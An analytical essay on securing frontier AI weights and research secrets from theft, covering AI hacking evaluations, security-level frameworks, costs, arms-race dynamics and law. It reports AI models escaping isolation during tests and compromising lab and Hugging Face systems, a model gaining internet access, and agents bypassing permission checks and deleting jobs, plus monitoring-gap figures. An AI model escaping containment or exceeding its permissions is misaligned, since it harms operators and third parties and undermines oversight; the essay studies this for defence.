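RAND's classes of attacker depend largely on how many skilled people an operation can use, and AI models can now do some of those people's work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over without human help. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range that requires a 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

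That was in April 2026. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network in every run they completed. The designers had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for its weakest class of attacker.

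The test was easier than a real theft. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error initially gave the models more access than intended, and nobody was defending the network. A real lab has staff who investigate alarms and can disconnect an intruder. The $168 figure also excludes the cost of getting a model without safeguards.

Tests on real software and hardware show more modest results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A leading state has specialists who might solve some of those, so for now AI probably helps weaker attackers more than it improves the best operations.

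However, the models' abilities are growing quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, which is roughly a sixfold increase each year. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, three months earlier the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and newer models have since beaten its projections.

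Criminals and spies are already using AI, but mostly not the strongest models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and argues that AI has largely removed the advantage in labour and tools that state operations had over individuals. All the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. In a separate analysis, Anthropic rated 56% of the people using AI for attacks as medium risk or higher in the second half of its study period, up from 33% in the first. Both analyses cover only the attackers Anthropic caught, so better detection could explain some of the rise.

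During internal tests of hacking ability, run with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Because the models started inside the company, the incident is better evidence of what a thief who already has a foothold could do than of what one trying to get in from abroad could do. Unlike the simulated networks, though, these were working systems at a leading lab.

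### What AI does for the defender

Labs can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and they have access to their newest models before anyone else. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which this early access may favour defenders. Anthropic held back Mythos 5 from general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, its effort to secure important software. The window will narrow as open models catch up, but a thief who stole an unreleased model could have its hacking capabilities much sooner.

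AI can also watch for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic uses Claude models to read records of how its staff and AI agents use its models, and sends about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. These monitoring models check all of the output in some common types of agent work, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. If an agent made 100 separate requests in that traffic, they would have about an 18% chance of checking at least one.

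Serious mistakes have gone undetected because of these gaps. An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't covered by this monitoring set agents to work on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agents launched others without the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only when they noticed that jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the deletion was an accident but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

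OpenAI changed how it contains its models after one of them gained limited internet access in September 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said it now trains frontier models with no live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI made these changes to control its own AI, but they also help against thieves. Cutting the training system off from the internet removes the easiest way to send out a new model's weights before release, though a model that serves customers has to stay connected to them in some way. Stopping the output quickly protects weights much better than it protects secrets. At 10 gigabytes a day, about 4 megabytes could leave in 35 seconds, which is a tiny part of a frontier model but 4,000 times the kilobyte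 in Dean's example. The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order to stop, so an undetected thief still has as long as before.

### The thief's overall chance

An estimate of the chance of stealing weights must combine the chance of reaching them with the chance of copying them undetected. The table uses the 2-terabyte file and the 10-gigabyte daily limit. It gives copying times for three cases: no further compression, compression of a file already as compact as K3, and the full 16-fold compression. The chances of reaching the weights and of detection are illustrative.

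| Chance of reaching the weights | Daily chance of detection | 200 days to copy | 50 days | 12.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 4% | 18% | 26% |
| 60% | 1% | 8% | 36% | 53% |
| 60% | 5% | Below 0.1% | 5% | 32% |

In the earlier example, once the ordinary ways to catch up had closed, theft was worthwhile if its chance of success was above about 11%. A thief with a 30% chance of reaching the weights would not try if copying them took 200 days, but would if it took 50. If AI doubled the chance of getting in but made detection five times as likely, a 50-day theft would no longer be worthwhile. A 12.5-day theft still would be, unless the lab also cut the daily limit on outgoing data to below 4 gigabytes. Better monitoring and tighter data limits therefore work best together.

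The odds of stealing a model depend heavily on the attacker. A criminal group would probably fail against OpenAI or Anthropic, if the reviews are right. A leading state that made the theft a top priority could probably succeed given time, because it could combine hacking with insiders and try again after a failure. If each attempt had a 5% chance and failures didn't make later attempts harder, ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of at least one success. The true figure would be lower, because a failed attempt often alerts the lab.

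No theft of a frontier lab's weights has been confirmed, which is some evidence that stealing them is harder than the reviews suggest. But states may have succeeded without anyone finding out, or may not have tried very hard while their companies could distil the same models at much less risk. A state probably has a much better chance of stealing research secrets, because it needs only one well-placed employee or a short look at the right messages.

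## What security the argument calls for, and what it costs

If a model is worth most to a thief while it speeds up its owner's research, a lab has to protect it as soon as staff start using it. If the lab waits until release, the model is least protected during the period when rivals have no legal way to learn from it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it to customers. Labs also save copies of the weights during training, and a late copy may be nearly as useful as the finished model, so the protection has to be in place before training ends.

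Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice makes a similar point about regulation in general. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) writes that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

A model used only for a lab's own research is easier to isolate than one the lab sells, because nobody outside the lab needs access to it. A lab has to connect a model it sells to the internet, and often runs it in other companies' data centres. The lab can therefore give a model its strongest protection during the months when a theft would do the most harm, if it has built the facilities in advance.

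### How much security a research speed-up needs

In the earlier example, a rival had no reason to steal once its chance of success fell below about 11%. Suppose the leader's research speeds up tenfold, and a month of its progress becomes worth ten times as much. The break-even chance then falls to about 1.1%, so the leader has to make theft ten times less likely to succeed to deter the same rival. The break-even chance would fall less if the rival lacked the chips to use what it stole.

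Some people who study AI risk tie the security a lab needs to how much AI speeds up research. One argued in an online debate that a lab needs SL5 for its weights by the time AI makes research ten times faster. This person used SL5 to mean that a top-priority Chinese operation would have only a 10% to 20% chance of stealing the weights within two years. Soon after that point, the lab would need the same protection for its research secrets, and against intruders who use the model on the lab's own chips without copying it.

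"Ten times faster" could describe the research or only the labour that goes into it. By the formula Tadepalli used, ten times the labour with no extra chips makes research only about 3.5 times as fast. The person who proposed SL5 accepted that SL5 might matter less in that case, but still wanted it.

Someone with experience of high-security computing replied that nobody could expect to protect a file in daily use against such an operation for two years. They also predicted that no lab would accept SL5's rules on isolation and suppliers. In their experience, organisations that ask for this level of protection install something much weaker and call it equivalent. A lab that followed the rules would more or less shut itself down and let a less careful company take the lead. They thought planning for what happens after a theft would be more useful.

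RAND's cautious definition of SL5 supports the first part of this reply. But a lab that stops nearly all attacks below OC5 forces a state to use one of its few top-priority operations, and stops most other attackers from stealing the model. A lab also doesn't have to choose between security and planning for a theft, because planning makes sense at every level of security.

### What SL5 would involve

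The most detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025. In its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) list a lab approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use for SL5. They argue that at that stage a model's economic value comes more from research inside the lab than from sales. They thank OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, among others, for contributing, though this doesn't mean that either endorses the whole draft.

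In this design, an automated researcher works on a network with no outside connections. Its weights sit in a smaller area of that network, the weight enclave, which runs only software that the lab has tested and signed. The model's experiments run on confined machines outside the enclave, which keeps untested code away from the weights. A physical limit on the enclave's connection caps how much data can leave, even if the software defences fail.

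Staff have to carry anything above that limit on encrypted drives, and each enclave has to fit inside one facility. Those two rules could prevent a lab from training a model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large updates many times a day. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could exchange updates once a day on drives, and they list this among their main open questions.

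The buildings would follow American government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They would have radio shielding, interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in, and no windows except where safety codes require them. Wireless devices would be forbidden. Only staff with the highest of five grades of vetting could enter unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. The lab would interview these employees and their references, and rescreen the employees every 13 months.

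The chips would have to keep the weights encrypted until they were inside the processor, and block access by the computer that houses it. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips fall short. The memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attack.

The draft covers a model's answers as well as its weights, since a spy who collected enough answers could distil the model. It also covers incoming material, because an automated researcher needs outside papers, code and data, any of which could contain text written to sabotage it. The lab would hold this material in a separate area and screen it, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing method reliably catches a sophisticated attack. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

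### Why the work has to start early

Thiergart and colleagues cover only the measures that take years to prepare. Chipmakers settle a chip's security features long before it goes on sale, so a lab can't wait until it needs those features to ask for them. The Task Force wants labs to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosts the project, AI will probably reach the thresholds for automated research before labs reach SL5 unless the labs change course. If preparations for SL5 finished at the end of 2028 and a lab took the full six months to switch, it would reach SL5 about 15 months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. With a research multiplier of 5, a lab would make as much progress in those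 15 months as it would in 75 months unaided, while its security was still below SL5.

Rivals can also learn from a public timetable when theft will become harder. A state that expected SL5 in 2029 would have reason to steal in 2028. China's leaders weigh a similar choice in *AI 2027*, between stealing at once and waiting until security improves.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes an American government programme to prepare for SL5 over two to three years. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate it. The military research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software, and the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter to find weaknesses. Nevo worked on both of RAND's security frameworks, so the proposal isn't independent support for them.

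The largest expense would be buildings. Nevo wants a feasibility study, followed by small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. The pilots could also house a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-scale data centres would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories.

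Nevo argues that preparing for SL5 doesn't slow AI down, because nobody has to use the tools until they need them. That makes preparation much easier to defend than immediate adoption. But a lab in a close race may keep putting off using the tools, and they protect nothing until they are in use. The cost is also uncertain. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends a small pilot, partly to find out whether advanced security is feasible and what it would cost.

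### Protecting know-how

SL5 for weights would leave many research secrets exposed in conversations, documents and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define insight security levels (ISLs), which add measures to protect these secrets to those for weights. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. From ISL3 upwards, the system depends on formal compartments, which means the lab sorts its secrets into groups and lets each employee see only the groups they need for their work.

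In the earlier example, each of 200 employees has a 1% chance of being a spy. If all of them know the lab's ten secrets, the lab has an 87% chance of losing all ten. If it divides the staff into ten teams of 20 and gives each team one secret, any given secret has only about an 18% chance of leaking. But then no employee can combine two secrets, and some of the 45 possible pairs might have led to a better model.

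The measures become much more intrusive between ISL3 and ISL5.

| Level | Compartments | Staff | Devices and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL3 | Written access lists, code words and a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment | Background screening, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour | Company devices only; no removable drives; no view of screens from outside |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys; two people needed to open the most sensitive material | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of relationships that create a risk, compulsory holidays, searches on leaving | No Wi-Fi or personal phones; soundproof and radio-shielded rooms; no outside AI coding assistants |
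| ISL5 | Staff on the most sensitive work confined to one compartment; separate suppliers for each | Government-style clearance, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Isolated facilities built to the standard for secret intelligence |

ISL4 includes compulsory holidays, because someone filling in for an employee may notice what a spy has been hiding. It also includes "canary traps", in which the lab gives different people slightly different versions of a document. If one version leaks, the lab knows whose copy it was.

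These rules affect daily work more than the rules for weights do, because a lab can't lock up an idea the way it can lock up a file. Even at RAND's SL2, weights stay on servers and off laptops, which rules out many kinds of attack at once. But researchers have to read, discuss and change the methods they are working on, and a spy can learn a method by overhearing a call or looking at a screen. Of the 44 kinds of attack that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list, six are specific to insights, including looking over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation.

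Automated research could make it easier to compartmentalize work. A lab can give each copy of an AI system access to a single compartment, without the risk of leaks that arises when employees travel, change jobs or talk to friends about their work. But the lab then loses some of the benefit of a system that could read everything and spot connections its staff had missed.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed that compartments are essential and that insiders are a primary risk. They disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the expense, although most people on both sides accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive. Some specialists in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding were worthwhile, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential.

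### What a lab loses by slowing down

Rosen, the former White House official, thinks labs need to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what staff can access. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these steps could also slow AI model development.

How much of a slowdown a lab should accept for security depends on how much damage a theft would do. In the earlier example, a theft of the weights left the leader 30 months ahead after half a year instead of 36. Security that slowed the leader by 20%, from a multiplier of 5 to 4, would reduce its lead by the same amount. A lab that cared only about its lead should therefore accept a slowdown of at most 20% to prevent a theft of the weights that was certain to happen, or 6% to prevent one with a 30% chance of happening.

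A thief who took the lab's methods as well would cut the lead to 18 months. To prevent that, the lab could accept a slowdown of up to 60% if the theft were otherwise certain, or up to 18% if the chance of theft were 30%. By this measure, the strict rules for protecting know-how can be worth the greater slowdown they cause.

In practice, security won't stop every theft, so the acceptable slowdown is smaller than these figures. But a thief could use the model for cyberattacks or weapons, and preventing that harm justifies a larger slowdown. People who think AI is developing too quickly would also count some of the delay as a benefit.

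The burden may also drive researchers away. Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that isolation and intense surveillance could put off the most talented. ISL5 would exclude some who wanted to stay, because it limits access to people cleared by a single country, and American labs employ many foreign researchers. A lab could lose fewer researchers by applying the strictest rules only to its most sensitive compartments, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow.

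### Safety findings and outside scrutiny

Secrecy can also keep useful safety research from other labs. At ISL4, a lab reviews papers, blog posts and social media for anything related to sensitive work. A method for correcting a model's bad behaviour may reveal how the lab trains its models, so a cautious reviewer might block its publication.

A lab can reduce the harm that secrecy does to safety research by publishing safety methods and protecting the ones that only make models more capable, but many methods improve both safety and capability. A lab that had kept reinforcement learning from human feedback secret for commercial advantage would also have held back a safety technique.

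Outside testers may lose access too. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute did not lose all access, since it published results for two of OpenAI's newest models on 1 December. The stated worry was what the models could do to American systems, not theft. But the case shows how quickly a security concern can interrupt testing by a close ally.

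Labs could bring testers inside instead, as Anthropic did with METR. Testers with the right vetting could work in the same isolated rooms as employees. The public would still have to trust a report that left out much of the evidence, as it did with METR's, and only testers acceptable to the lab or its government would get in.

### Who controls a model that few people can see

If only a few people know what a lab's best system can do, few can object to how its leaders use it. Katzke and Futerman make this argument about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. They argue that a country that built it in a race would do so quickly, secretly and without public input. The few people controlling it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed.

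Some security rules work against this danger. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people for critical operations on the weights, so no executive could copy the model alone. RAND's ISL2 includes protection for whistleblowers. However, a two-person rule doesn't limit what the lab's leaders tell the model to do, and compartments limit what a whistleblower can see. A lab that wanted strong security without this concentration of power would need outsiders with the authority to inspect every compartment, and each inspector would be another person a spy could recruit.

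### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman also argue that strong security could lead to war. The case for an American race to superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that its rivals know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions. If rivals can steal the work, they keep pace and the race gains the leader little. But if security stops them, they may attack the project before it succeeds, because they would otherwise be at the leader's mercy.

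Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons rivals might not attack the leader's project, and reject them all. Rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then the leader would have no reason to race. The leader might hide its progress, but the project's power use, suppliers and staff would probably reveal it. Rivals might believe they could still win, but only if the race were so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Strong security could even make an attack easier, because it concentrates the project in fewer places.

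The dilemma is much less severe for labs' current AI systems. A system that doubles the pace of research doesn't threaten another country's nuclear weapons, and few governments would risk war to stop it. The danger grows if AI speeds up research by larger and larger factors and governments come to believe that they can't catch up with the leader.

Security also comes in degrees, and a rival that can steal some secrets, distil older models and learn roughly how far the leader has got is less desperate than one that gets nothing. But weak security can itself lead to conflict. In *AI 2027*, the American president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent because China has stolen a model.

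Katzke and Futerman themselves propose that states agree not to build superintelligence. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table shows one state's payoffs, using their illustrative numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

The payoffs here follow the paper's definition of a trust dilemma. On the usual reading, the paper's own table swaps the 0 and the 2, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. With the payoffs used here, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the rival has more than an 11% chance of doing the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 50%. The case for cooperation depends heavily on how bad each state thinks a race would be.

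An agreement would also need a way to check that both sides were keeping it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be large and distinctive enough to detect. But SL5 facilities are shielded and isolated, and ISL5 rules out routine sharing with foreign governments. States that wanted both this level of security and a treaty would need checks that inspectors could make without seeing the research, such as measuring a site's electricity use.

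### Who should pay

A lab bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion, and that $1 billion of security would cut the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. The lab would refuse to pay for the security because it would save only $0.4 billion on average, even though society as a whole would save $4 billion.

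In December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects communications and finance. Faisal points out that an adversary who stole such a discovery could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data. Most of the damage would fall on governments, banks and their customers rather than on the AI company.

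Nevo adds that competition discourages spending on security, because a lab that pays for it falls behind labs that don't. A rule covering all American labs would remove that disadvantage at home, but not against foreign competitors. The argument is weaker for a lab that keeps its best model for its own research, because such a lab already has a strong commercial reason to protect the model.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". According to Faisal, she saw a mismatch between what labs say about the risks and what they spend on cybersecurity. OpenAI has also called on governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control. That requirement would bind its competitors too, which makes the proposal less of a sacrifice for OpenAI.

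Other writers would put more responsibility on the state. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) compares labs working towards the most advanced AI to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories, and says that disclosure rules are nowhere near enough to protect them. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

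A government can contribute things a lab can't buy. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends sharing official intelligence and cybersecurity expertise with AI companies, and Rosen wants labs to see classified assessments of the threats they face. IAPS proposes that the NSA help labs and data centres detect attacks, on a voluntary basis. This help could cost the public far less than new data centres. But a lab that depends on the government for clearances, warnings and buildings will find it harder to refuse the government's requests to use its models.

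Labs and the public could split the cost according to who benefits. Labs would pay for the measures that protect their own profits, up to about SL3 and ISL3, and the public would help pay the additional cost of defending against states. Companies in defence and other regulated industries already work with measures like those at ISL3, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, while ISL4 and ISL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

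### What the law requires

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, is unusual in explicitly covering unreleased models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), large developers must publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a lab could comply by accurately describing modest security.

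An analysis for the California Legislature says developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and the state keeps them confidential. This hides information about internal models from rivals, but also from the public.

The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and their exfiltration, among these only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A state that quietly stole an automated researcher to speed up its own research would probably injure nobody, so the lab might have no duty under this part of the law to report the theft. According to the California Assembly (2025), lawmakers also cut the maximum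 penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

Illinois has gone further. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to adopt safeguards against the theft of weights, not just describe them, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. How much this changes in practice will depend on what regulators and courts accept as adequate.

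In Europe, the AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware they run on. Companies can show that they comply by signing the code of practice of July 2025. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outside attackers. They must protect the model until they delete or publish its weights, and the code has specific measures for unreleased weights. A model weaker than one that anyone can download is exempt, which fits the argument that theft gains little when a free alternative exists.

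The code doesn't tie the level of security to how much a model speeds up research. It is also based on a law about models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover a system that a lab used only for its own research in America.

### What labs have promised

The labs' frameworks have linked security to automated research more directly than the laws do. OpenAI's April 2025 version set a "Critical" threshold for models that improve AI themselves. A model would reach it by becoming a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months. The second test amounts to a research multiplier of about 5. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

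Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended protection equivalent to SL3 for a model that substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 for one that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams. Nevo criticised the framework for recommending only SL2 for models that could help someone cause mass casualties.

Anthropic's policy in the spring of 2025 had the lowest threshold. It called for at least protection against theft by states once AI progress reached twice its average pace from 2018 to 2024. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast, but it uses a later baseline, so the estimate doesn't show that the company has crossed the threshold. It does suggest that the threshold, which once looked distant, may be close, and Anthropic concedes that its security can't stop a capable state.

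Companies revise these frameworks often, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy since then. Under SB 53, a lab can still weaken such a promise when it becomes expensive to keep, but it must publish the new version and explain the change.
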